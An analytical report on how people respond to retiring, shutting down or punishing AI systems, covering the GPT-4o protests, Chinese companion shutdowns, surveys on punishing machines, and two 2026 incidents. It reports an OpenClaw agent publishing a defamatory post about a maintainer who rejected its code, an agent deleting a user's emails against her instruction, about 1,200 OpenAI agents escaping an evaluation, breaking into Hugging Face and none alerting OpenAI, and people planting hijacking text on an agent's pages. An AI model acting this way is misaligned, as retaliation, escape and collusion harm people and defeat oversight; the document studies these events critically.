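Earlier cases involved apps made solely for companionship. In 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that lets people create an AI friend or partner, removed erotic role-play. The companions could still talk, but according to research that Lai summarises, many users experienced the change as their companion's death. They expressed grief and a sense of betrayal, which were also motives in the later GPT-4o protest.

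In the Replika case, people mourned the way a chatbot used to treat them, even though it was still running. Grief is therefore a poor guide to whether people object to a shutdown itself, since a company can cause much the same distress by changing how a model behaves.

Lai describes a study by Jaime Banks of how users responded when another companion app, Soulmate, closed down. Some tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, while those who saw it as bound to the app grieved over a death they could not undo. Many GPT-4o users held the second view. One said of a chatbot named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai suggests that this is why so few of them talked about moving elsewhere. If a companion exists only on one company's servers, users can save it only by persuading the company to keep it running.

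In China, the pressure to withdraw AI companions came from the government. New rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, prohibit content that encourages unhealthy emotional dependence at the expense of real relationships, or that provokes extreme emotions in minors, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would disable the custom agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Most of these agents were characters to talk to, and virtual boyfriends and girlfriends were among the most popular.

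Doubao alone has more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*, though the number who had made a companion is unknown. Doubao gave users 12 days' notice. Qwen gave six days' notice for its humanlike agents and told users they would also lose their earlier conversations.

There is little evidence about how Chinese users reacted. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they protested at losing their chat histories. The protests could reflect either grief or concern for the companion, because a chat history is a record of the user's own life and the closest thing the companion has to a memory. Doubao said that users would not be able to view or recover the data after 15 October, which gave them some time to save it. It also directed them to a separate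 companion app, where some may have been able to start again.

GPT-4o also had devoted fans in China, who used VPNs to reach it because ChatGPT is blocked there. The Hans India reports that they threatened to cancel their subscriptions, criticised Altman in public and wrote to OpenAI's investors. The reports on Doubao and Qwen describe nothing so organised. That may be because the reports date from the first days after the announcements, or because people are more cautious about opposing a rule from Beijing than a decision by an American company. The difference does not show that Doubao and Qwen users cared less.

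### What the protest achieved

The first protest led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o within days. The final removal came 190 days after the first, so the users gained about six months. Sympathy for the model doesn't fully explain the reversal. OpenAI said that paying customers needed time and liked the model's warmth, and a company has a commercial reason to listen to paying customers whatever they feel.

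The second protest was bigger but achieved less. Posting under #keep4o peaked around the retirement in February 2026, according to Wu, yet OpenAI kept to its date. By then the company had newer models it considered ready to replace GPT-4o, few people were choosing the old model, and the lawsuits had made it a liability. The size of the protest seems to have mattered less than how much OpenAI stood to lose by ignoring it.

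In the switch-off experiments, the person who heard the robot's plea also decided whether to switch it off. Users attached to GPT-4o could only try to persuade the people who controlled it, some of whom openly mocked them. Even very strong feelings among users may therefore do little to prevent a shutdown if the operator does not share them.

OpenAI says that feedback from the protest directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, though the movement found GPT-5.1 colder than GPT-4o. If developers respond to grief over one model by making the next one warmer, they may also make the next one harder to retire. Users complained again in November 2026 when OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Fans said that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior, but people also say this about new versions of software they have no attachment to.

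Some supporters of GPT-4o still want to preserve it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an October 2026 proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive. Its author compares this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. OpenAI would not have to keep running the model, but it could no longer shut it down, since anyone with a copy and enough computing power could run it.

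If the claims in the lawsuits are true, the six-month delay meant that the subscribers most attached to GPT-4o kept using a harmful model for longer. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued after the first removal that people deserve at least several months to move between models, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Such a rule would have been hard to apply to GPT-4o, because its defenders and the people suing OpenAI disagreed about whether it was doing any harm.

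## How people responded when AI agents did harm in 2026

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents did damage while acting largely on their own. In February, an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. GPT-4o, by contrast, mostly talked, and many of its defenders denied that it had hurt anyone.

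### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing graphs, with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that people's coding agents had been sending in so much poor work that any new code now needed a human who could show that they understood it.

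On 10 February, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change on the code-sharing site GitHub that seemed to speed up matplotlib by about 36%, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer, give it a personality and leave it to work. Shambaugh rejected the change. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, he says he had written up the task so beginners could learn from it, and that such teaching is wasted on an AI agent.

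The agent then looked into Shambaugh's work and personal life and published a post about him. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the post to 11 February. In the first post of his own series, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh says the agent accused him of being insecure and afraid of competition, presented invented details as fact and called the rejection discrimination. In *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, Spiers quotes the agent urging readers not to let "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" decide who could contribute.

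Shambaugh wrote that watching young AI agents get angry was "funny, almost endearing", but that the appropriate emotional response was terror. He explained on The Shamblog that he already knew an AI had written the rant, so he did not fear that an obsessive human might want to hurt him physically.

He answered the agent politely on GitHub and promised it "grace". He told it that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how such an unprecedented situation developed. He added that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct. NDTV reports that the maintainers locked the discussion after it went viral.

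Before it had done anything wrong, the agent faced a stricter rule than a human beginner, who could have submitted the same code and got help with it. After the attack, Shambaugh was more lenient with the agent than he would normally have been with a person, which is the opposite of what the argument from low empathy predicts. However, the reason he gave for waiting was curiosity about a new kind of event, not pity, and he might be less patient if such attacks became common.

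### Readers who took the agent's side

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where people had linked directly to the agent's post, and less often where they had linked to his own account of the incident or the full GitHub discussion.

His estimate is informal and depends on which discussions he read. Suppose 40% of commenters sided with the agent under links to its post and 10% did elsewhere. If he read equal numbers of both kinds of comment, he would get 25%. If three quarters of the comments he read came from elsewhere, he would get 17.5%.

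Shambaugh says these people asked why he hadn't merged the code if it was good. He replied that the task was meant for beginners, and that the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth merging, whoever wrote it. Much of this support may have involved no sympathy for the agent, since a person can believe that a project should judge code on its quality without caring what happens to the agent that wrote it.

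A few readers of Shambaugh's blog went further. One pointed out that a human would also have been annoyed by the rejection, refused to call the agent malicious and considered it "a victim". Another, writing after the agent's owner came forward, told Shambaugh that the AI would have said nothing bad if he had treated it more nicely. This reader wanted AI to have the same rights as humans, a kind of demand Suleyman predicts, and recommended a campaign group. The next commenter took it as a joke. Other readers insisted that the agent had no feelings to hurt or that nobody was there. A handful of blog comments is too few to show how common either view is.

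Shambaugh attributes the agent's support to its post, which he calls well crafted and emotionally compelling, and to the effort of checking every claim. Readers who saw only the agent's version may have felt for a newcomer shut out by a jealous insider, or they may have believed its facts. Researchers could show the same post to two groups, telling one that a human wrote it and the other that an AI agent did. If the same share of each group sided with the author, the agent would have gained support by telling a good story, and its being a machine would have made little difference.

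Some people acted against the agent. Readers commenting on The Shamblog reported that people had covered the agent's GitHub pages with text designed to make some AI models refuse to continue, or to hijack any model that read it. One of these readers wrote that the humans scared them most. The people who posted the text may have wanted to stop the agent, punish it or amuse themselves. An earlier commenter had wondered whether there was "a way to have fun" by giving such agents pointless tasks or getting them to turn themselves off.

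### What the owner disclosed

The agent's owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder, the owner apologised to Shambaugh and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before the agent published it. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software.

In their fuller statement on The Shamblog, they describe supervising the agent very little. They mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When it told them about comments on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They also published the file that defined its personality, known in OpenClaw as the agent's soul. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to back down if it was right, but also not to be an "asshole".

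When the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the owner told it to "act more professional". A manager would probably have responded more harshly to an employee who published such an attack. The owner kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Shambaugh suspects that the owner was too interested in how the experiment would turn out to shut the agent down. If he is right, the agent avoided first a ban and then a shutdown because people were curious. Two of Horstmann's participants had also left Nao on out of curiosity.

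We can't check the owner's story. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. By his estimates, there is a one in four chance that people who defended or condemned "the agent" were responding to a person's decision.

Before the owner came forward, the agent's account posted a comment about discipline. According to the comment, a boss can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, but an owner can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. Shambaugh found the comment confused but thought it explained the underlying problem well. The comment omits the obvious remedy of switching the agent off, but owners do lack a milder sanction that would reliably change an agent's behavior.

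Shambaugh contrasts the agent with a human who did wrong in the same affair. The news site Ars Technica reported on the incident with quotations from him that an AI had invented. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and more than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working as it should, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with and the site had a reputation to repair. The agent had also published an apology but left the attack online.

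Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to shut it down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record of what had happened. The account then went inactive, though he does not say who stopped the agent or whether it was still running elsewhere. One of its late posts was titled *My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out*, which sounds like a farewell. Shambaugh mentions no protest over the agent's disappearance, but he was writing only a day later, and readers who thought he should have accepted its code had no particular reason to want the agent kept running.

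### Bans and blame

The closest thing to a ban in this case is matplotlib's rule against code from unsupervised agents, which applies however well an agent behaves. The rule is meant to save volunteers' time, so it is weak evidence of how people punish a particular agent for doing wrong. Well-documented cases of a platform banning an individual AI agent for misconduct are hard to find. Such bans may be rare, or platforms may remove troublesome bots so routinely that nobody writes about it.

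Banning a single agent may also achieve little, because its owner could presumably bring it back under another name. Shambaugh points out that an agent like MJ Rathbun is untraceable and that people can edit and copy it endlessly. He therefore wants rules that make agents identifiable and their owners liable, and that require platforms to enforce both.

Other people also held humans responsible for what agents did. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) argued that an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can, so any blame belongs to the person using it. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* describes a hypothetical in which agents write for its volunteer-run magazine or complete professional exams for actuaries, and predicts that volunteers would identify and discipline the agents' creators. One of Shambaugh's readers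 proposed charging agents the equivalent of $100 for each piece of code they submit, so that owners would hesitate to run them.

People who think of an agent as a typewriter may therefore switch it off without any qualms and reserve their anger for its owner.

### Owners who like their agents

Some owners treat their OpenClaw agents as companions. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the writer calls his agent Cy, exchanges voice messages with it while cooking and once asked it to phone him to chat about his projects. His friend has an agent called Samantha. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an owner asks an agent why it has changed so little of its soul file, and it replies that it hasn't had enough experience to rewrite the foundations. The owner finds this "meaningfully different" from any other AI system they have tried.

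These owners sound friendly and fascinated, but naming an agent is weak evidence of empathy, since people also name boats. Neither account shows how attached the owner is, because the agents were behaving well and nobody had a reason to switch them off.

Willison (2026) reproduces a post by an owner who told her agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete the emails in her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Horstmann's participants, by contrast, lost nothing by leaving the robot Nao on. This is only one case, and she may never have been fond of the agent, but it fits the suspicion that people hesitate much less to shut down a machine once it is harming them.

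### The response to the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced a break-in to its systems and said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, OpenAI then said that two of its most capable models were responsible. The agents had escaped from a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that of roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI to what the group was doing, and none did.

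Much of the blame fell on OpenAI. Cowen and Pearson note that it would be the clear target if Hugging Face wanted to sue, because it had both made and used the models. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, calls the agents' loyalty to one another "terrifying". The writer could explain it only by "gross negligence, malice or recklessness" among the people who designed the training. OpenAI admitted that it could have responded sooner to early signs of misbehaviour, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

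Others doubted that the agents had done anything remarkable. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a social media user who thought the story was a marketing pitch for OpenAI's models. Anyone who believed this would have seen no agent to pity or punish. Platformer calls the idea ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up with law enforcement involved.

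According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it later paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). These measures were temporary and seemed intended to prevent further harm. OpenAI was slow to stop the attack because it hadn't noticed the agents' misconduct, so the delay isn't a sign of sympathy.

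Officials also directed their questions at companies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but Axios reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

There was also some doubt about whether OpenAI could shut down all the agents. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up lasting deployments outside the company's control. He presented this only as a possibility. If it were true, people's ability to shut the agents down would matter more than their willingness to do so.

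The agents wrote many things that might have moved people. Axios reports that agents urged one another to accept sacrifice, including "permadeath", and that one argued its sacrifice could "save hundreds". Another stopped short of deleting Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", though it kept using its illicit access. Gizmodo described the behaviour of such groups of agents as "eerily human".

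The commentators who drew attention responded mainly with alarm, and The Peak describes a growing number who saw the attack as a "warning shot". Public expressions of sympathy for the agents are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that nobody felt any. News reports mostly quote experts and officials, and a few sympathetic remarks in a forum would be easy to miss. The two readers who spoke up for MJ Rathbun might also have gone unnoticed if they hadn't written on the victim's own blog.

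Some experts objected to the way the press portrayed the agents. Scientific American warned that the word "rogue" suggests rebellion or malice, and quoted Alan Woodward, who said the behavior was not really "running amok". On this view, an agent had pursued its objective much further than the researchers intended. This explanation makes the agent seem less malicious but gives people no reason to feel sorry for it.

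### One agent with a grievance and a crowd without one

MJ Rathbun had a name and a blog, and complained publicly about unfair treatment, which most people have experienced. OpenAI's agents wrote to one another, and outsiders read their messages weeks later in reports about a crime. It would be natural for people to feel more for MJ Rathbun. Darling's experiment with the toy insect gives this idea some support, but a name may add little, because a story without one made people hesitate about as much as the story about Frank.

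The incidents also differ in several other ways that could affect sympathy.

| | MJ Rathbun | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | One | About 1,200 |
| Readers they addressed | The public | One another |
| Victim | A volunteer | A company |
| Harm | Damage to a reputation | A break-in at a company |
| Complaint against the victim | Unfair rejection of code | None reported |
| Humans behind them | An anonymous owner | OpenAI |
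| Estimated public support | About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw | No estimate |

Any of these differences could explain why the first agent found defenders. People may excuse an insulting blog post more readily than a break-in. Some thought MJ Rathbun was right about its code, but Hugging Face had done nothing to the agents that attacked it. The last row is hard to compare because Shambaugh made a rough count of comments in February, but nobody seems to have done the same for the July attack. With only two incidents, we can't tell which difference mattered, or even be sure that the agents in the second got less sympathy.

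An experiment could keep the harm the same and vary the details about who caused it. Participants might read that an agent had sent everyone in an office false accusations about a colleague. The agent could have a name or only a serial number, and it could either complain of unfair treatment or say nothing. Another group would read about a human who had done the same thing. Participants would then decide whether to bar the agent or human from the office's systems. If the complaint made people more lenient and the name did not, we would know that they had responded to the agent's claim of unfair treatment.

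That result would also mean that an owner could make people more likely to sympathise with an agent by giving it a name and a grievance. Writing these could take just a few minutes, since MJ Rathbun's personality came from a page of plain English.

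## Whether people want an AI punished for the harm it caused

Much of the blame for the Hugging Face break-in fell on OpenAI rather than its agents. But when researchers ask people directly, many want the machine punished too, though less than they would want a human punished for the same act.

### A survey about medicine and war

Lima, Cha and colleagues surveyed 3,315 people in the United States for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Each participant read about one offence, set in either medicine or war. The culprit was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". Participants rated how responsible the culprit was, how much they would punish it and how aware it was of its actions. They used a four-point scale, which the averages imply ran from 0 to 3.

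| Average rating | AI or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

The argument from low empathy depends on this comparison, and the result counts against the argument. Participants assigned the machine about one point less punishment, a third of the scale. Whether the machine had a body made no noteworthy difference, but participants punished autonomous culprits slightly more than supervised ones.

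The average answer was 1.42, but participants disagreed considerably. The standard deviation was 1.28, compared with about 1.12 if they had been spread evenly over the four answers, so the answers must have clustered towards the two ends of the scale. Lima and colleagues confirm that a significant number of people assigned the machine no punishment, and others must have wanted a lot.

Participants who would judge a machine first answered five questions about punishing machines. Three were about whether punishment would achieve its usual aims, and two were about what the law would need before it could punish a machine. A machine that owns nothing can't pay compensation under civil law, and it is hard to imagine a criminal sentence for a machine with no physical independence. The averages below appear to be on a scale from −2 to 2, where negative numbers mean disagreement. The last column shows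 how each answer correlated with the amount of punishment the person later assigned.

| Belief or concession | Average | Correlation with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment would reform the machine | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Punishment would deter it from offending again | −0.75 | 0.34 |
| Punishment would achieve retribution | −0.89 | 0.28 |
| Machines should have physical independence | −0.55 | 0.21 |
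| Machines should hold assets | −0.96 | 0.11 |

People therefore wanted to punish machines but doubted that punishment would deter them or achieve retribution. They were also unwilling to grant machines what a court would need to punish them.

People who firmly believed in reforming machines asked for no more punishment than people who didn't (a correlation of −0.02). This counts against Lima and colleagues' suggestion that reform may be the crucial part of what people want. They suggest this because reform was the only aim participants thought punishment could achieve. People who believed more in deterrence and retribution did ask for more punishment, but a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from participants who hoped that punishing the machine would teach humans a lesson. Lima and colleagues raise this possibility, but their question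 about deterrence concerned only the machine.

We also don't know how sceptical the participants would have been about punishing a person, because those who judged a human culprit did not answer the five questions. Many people doubt that prison deters or reforms anybody.

Participants wanted people punished as well as machines. They also rated others who might be liable, such as the manufacturer and the supervisor, and thought all of them deserved punishment to a similar degree. They wanted more punishment for supervisors who had been supervising the machine, and more for everyone else when nobody had been supervising it. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to match the country's population, gave similar results.

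### Danaher's retribution gap

The philosopher John Danaher had predicted a conflict of this kind. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), is concerned with robots that can do a lot without human control. A self-driving car qualifies, but a drone that a pilot steers from the ground does not, because the pilot can take the blame. His argument has six steps:

1. When an agent causes moral harm, people want to see it punished because it deserves to be, or else want to punish someone responsible for it.
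2. As robots take over more activities, they will cause more of the harm.
3. So people will increasingly want retribution against robots, or against the people who make and program them.
4. But neither the robots nor their makers will be fitting targets.
5. If people want retribution and there is no fitting target, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create a retribution gap.

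Danaher supports the first step with evidence that every human society punishes, that people will pay to punish someone who breaks a group's rules, and that they match the penalty to how blameworthy the culprit is even when they say they care about deterrence.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Retributive blame requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent to cause the harm or reckless indifference to it, and Danaher doubts that robots can have one. Their makers can, but a machine that keeps learning can behave in ways they neither intended nor expected. Large teams build such machines, so each member's share of the blame may be tiny compared with the harm. Danaher claims only that blaming makers becomes harder as their machines become more independent, not that makers are always innocent. The forum writer who blamed OpenAI's training designers in effect denied that there was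 any gap in that case.

Compensating the victim still leaves people who want punishment without anyone who deserves to suffer for the harm. An insurance fund can cover the victim's medical bills, or the law can make a manufacturer pay whether or not it was at fault.

A strict believer in retribution could reply that there is no retribution gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping a punishment they deserve. Danaher accepts this as a point about justice but still worries that people whose wish for retribution goes unfulfilled will find a scapegoat. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), Kraaijeveld tries to undermine the moral intuition behind that wish by explaining where it comes from. Lima and colleagues take from his work the suggestion that people may have to learn to control such intuitions. But a victim can still feel the urge to punish after accepting that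 it is irrational.

Lima and colleagues regard their results as agreeing with Danaher, and their participants did want to punish machines. But the results fit his argument less closely than the researchers suggest. The first step of his argument is that people want retribution, whereas most participants doubted that punishing a machine would provide it. Participants also readily found humans to punish, though a survey can't settle the moral question of whether those humans deserved it.

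### What people think the machine knew

Ordinary people may disagree with Danaher's view that robots lack guilty minds. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 Americans one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting firm, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". Jarvis knew about the pollution in some versions but not in others. In some versions a dry season made many local people ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

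On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also rated whether he knew he would pollute the water, whether he wanted to, and whether he did so intentionally.

Participants' judgments depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. They thought it was wrong to pollute the water knowingly but not unknowingly, and whether Jarvis was a person, a firm or a robot made no significant overall difference. They also attributed knowledge and desire to all three at about the same level. Stuart and Kneer conclude from these two ratings that people see a guilty mind in a machine.

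People might say a robot "knows" something in the way they say a thermostat knows the room is cold. To test this, Stuart and Kneer showed participants four descriptions on one screen: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. Participants were no more inclined to choose the cautious wordings for the robot than for the human.

The story may have produced some of this agreement. Half the participants had just read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", so their agreement that he knew partly shows they were paying attention. The description also used "who" for the robot and referred to decisions of "his own". Lima's participants, by contrast, rated a machine's awareness at only 0.54 out of 3. People may accept that a machine knows something when they read it in a story, but not assume it otherwise.

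When the pollution made people ill, participants blamed the robot significantly less than the human or the firm. Strangely, they also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. This effect may be due to chance, since the difference was barely significant for the robot that knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant for the one that didn't (p = 0.078). It also seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that people judge machines more harshly for unintended harm, although that study asked about wrongness instead of blame and used nine scenarios instead of one.

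Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation for the effect, if it is real, is that when someone gets hurt, people look for the human who is really responsible. When nobody gets hurt, they have no need to do this and can blame the robot freely. This would fit the way people turned to OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. However, participants could rate only Jarvis, not the farming company, so the experiment can't show whether they blamed someone else instead.

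### A robot that confesses

None of these results shows whether people's view of a machine's feelings affects their wish to punish it. *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing this. In its three studies, the robot Nao described working in a coal mine when a runaway train threatened four miners. Nao could have flipped a switch to divert the train, which would have killed one other miner instead. It did not, and the four miners died.

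Nao reported this flatly to half the participants. For the other half, it lowered its head, its eyes glowed blue, and it said it felt guilty and ashamed. Participants then rated how much blame and punishment it deserved for the deaths, from 1 (none) to 7 (the maximum). Two of the studies showed videos online to 108 American and 106 Dutch participants. In the third, 106 people met Nao in a Dutch laboratory.

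Online participants gave the robot Nao higher average ratings for blame than for punishment, although the paper's title suggests that people would sooner punish a robot than blame it. The Americans' averages were 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment, and the Dutch averages were 2.59 and 2.18. The title is based on statistical models in which the mental capacities that people saw in Nao helped to predict how much they would punish it, but not how much they would blame it.

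Lee and colleagues conclude that people may punish a robot because they think it lacks feelings. If so, that would be good evidence for the argument from low empathy. Their own figures point the other way for most participants. In an additional analysis of the American study, each extra point of perceived experience (the capacity to feel) roughly doubled the odds of a higher punishment rating. In the Dutch online study, the effect of perceived experience depended on perceived agency, the capacity to plan and choose:

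change in log odds of more punishment per point of experience = 1.93 − 0.36 × agency

People who saw more feeling in Nao wanted to punish it more, as long as they rated its agency below about 5.4 on the seven-point scale. The average agency rating was below that level for both the flat Nao (3.87) and the ashamed Nao (5.04). Only people who rated its agency unusually high showed the opposite tendency.

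The evidence that people want to punish only robots they think can feel the punishment is also weak, though doing so would make some sense. People who see more agency in a robot usually see more feeling in it too, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other in a statistical model. Some online participants may also have given high ratings on every question. In the laboratory, neither perceived agency nor perceived feeling predicted punishment, and Lee and colleagues describe the results across the studies as inconsistent.

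In the laboratory study, compassion rose by 0.89 points among people who met the ashamed Nao and by 0.32 among those who met the flat one. Changes in compassion had no notable relationship with punishment, but people who became angrier or more disgusted wanted more punishment (correlations of 0.35 and 0.40). This suggests that anger increases the desire to punish more than compassion reduces it. However, this was a weak test, because people who met Nao face to face were generally unwilling to punish it, which left little room for compassion to reduce punishment further.

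It was also doubtful whether Nao was to blame. Only about a third of the Americans and a quarter of the Dutch online participants said they would have flipped the switch themselves. No group was asked to judge a human who had made the same choice.

### Revenge for the victim's benefit

Punishing a machine might help the victim even if it makes no sense as retribution. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" when the law's response to harm by an AI leaves victims and the public unsatisfied. This can happen without a retribution gap. For example, a court might convict a grossly negligent engineer who deserves it, while the victim still feels that the self-driving car went unpunished. Destroying the car might also satisfy the victim even though the car isn't to blame.

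Mulligan would close this gap by letting victims take revenge on the robot. She imagines a gardening robot that learns from experience and starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. Other robots of the same model behave normally, and its programmers can't explain what went wrong. In her view, the robot is the best answer to who caused the damage, so being angry with it is no more confused than being angry with a dog that has bitten the postman.

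Mulligan adds that the case for revenge may be stronger against a robot than against a human or an animal. She sees "no reason to spare the rod", because the robot will feel neither pain nor shame. This is close to the argument from low empathy, but she is arguing about what people are allowed to do to a robot, not predicting that they will find it easy.

Mulligan regards the wrongdoer's suffering as only a means of restoring the victim's standing, which is why a victim may value an apology or a court's award of one dollar. This view also creates a difficulty for her proposal, because one study she cites found revenge satisfying when wrongdoers understood that they were suffering for what they had done, and a robot may be unable to show this understanding convincingly. Mulligan would therefore have a court or another authority publicly recognise the wrong.

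She suggests several penalties. An expert could wipe the robot's memory and make it learn again from the beginning. The state could confiscate the robot, as it can a dangerous dog. Or the court could give it to the victim to keep or destroy, following an early medieval practice for animals and objects that had killed someone.

Eng and Yam's participants felt a weaker sense of justice after punishing machines, and Mulligan herself cites research in which taking revenge prolonged people's bad feelings by keeping the offence on their minds. The penalties she proposes suit a robot with a body better than an AI agent, because a victim who is given one copy of a program and deletes it may know that thousands of others are still running. Ungless and colleagues ask who the accused would be when an AI exists in several versions.

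A more serious worry is that companies would welcome their machines taking the blame. Danaher reviews studies in which people held a robot more responsible if it looked human and didn't explain what it was doing. A company could draw blame away from itself by designing its robots that way. Ungless and colleagues discuss a related tactic called agency laundering, in which a company uses an algorithm to distance itself from something it is responsible for. They give the example of Air Canada, which tried to distance itself from its chatbot after the chatbot misled a customer. The attempt failed because a ruling held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website.

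Mulligan partly answers this by separating compensation from satisfaction. The manufacturer could still have to pay while the victim took revenge on the robot. But that protects only the victim's compensation. A manager who ought to be prosecuted, or a company that ought to lose its good name, could still benefit from the robot's punishment.

Lima's participants were willing to punish the machine and the people around it, but they rated each one separately and never saw anyone actually punished. Ungless and colleagues list as an open question whether blaming an AI reduces the blame left for its developers. Researchers could test this by telling half their participants that a court had already ordered the robot's destruction, then asking everyone how large a fine the manufacturer should pay. If that half chose smaller fines, punishing robots would save manufacturers money.

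Ungless and colleagues also ask whether people regard deletion or reassignment to other work as punishment, and whether what people say about punishing AI matches what they do. In Ferdig and Mishra's experiment, the players who gave up money to penalise an unfair program later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it.

### One harm and two culprits

A hypothetical case shows how believing that a machine can't suffer affects each aim of punishment. Suppose the clerk ordering medicines for a care home skips a compulsory allergy check to save time, and a resident spends a week in hospital. The clerk is a man called Martin in one version and an AI agent in the other. The resident's daughter believes that Martin has feelings and the agent has none.

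If she wants retribution, she can take plenty from Martin, including his wages, reputation and peace of mind, but she may hold back because she can imagine his distress. She has no such reason to hold back from acting against the agent, but she also can't cause it any distress.

The threat of dismissal deters Martin if he fears it, and seeing him dismissed may make other clerks more careful. The agent has no such fear unless its developers build in an aversion to punishment. Ungless and colleagues note that doing so raises the problem of artificial suffering, and people would again have reason to pity an agent that could suffer. Destroying the agent might still deter care homes from using unreliable software, if the agent were expensive enough to replace.

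The home could try to reform Martin with a warning and a training course. It could also correct the agent's instructions and test whether the agent now runs the check every time. That would probably be more reliable than a training course, but the daughter might well call it a repair rather than a punishment.

To prevent another mistake, the home could dismiss Martin, which might cost him his livelihood, or switch the agent off. Because the daughter doesn't believe the agent has feelings, she has one less reason to hesitate over switching it off, and her disbelief doesn't affect the goal of preventing another mistake.

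Finally, the daughter may want somebody to acknowledge that her mother was wronged. Martin can apologise and mean it. The agent can write a better apology, but she won't think anyone is sorry. A statement from the home's manager would probably mean more to her.

A simple sum shows when low empathy makes people harsher. Let *s* be how much a person thinks the culprit can suffer, from 0 to 1. Let *p* be the value they place on preventing further harm, *r* the value they place on making the culprit suffer for it, and *e* the strength of their pity. Their support for acting against the culprit is then:

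support = *p* + (*r* − *e*) × *s*

Suppose a forgiving colleague has *p* = 2, *r* = 1 and *e* = 4. If *s* is 1 for Martin and 0.1 for the agent, the colleague's support is −1 for dismissing Martin and 1.7 for switching off the agent. The colleague would keep Martin and switch off the agent, as the argument from low empathy predicts. The daughter is angrier, with *p* = 2, *r* = 6 and *e* = 1. She would act against both, but her support is 7 against Martin and only 2 against the agent, because she believes it has no feelings and so gives it an *s* of 0.

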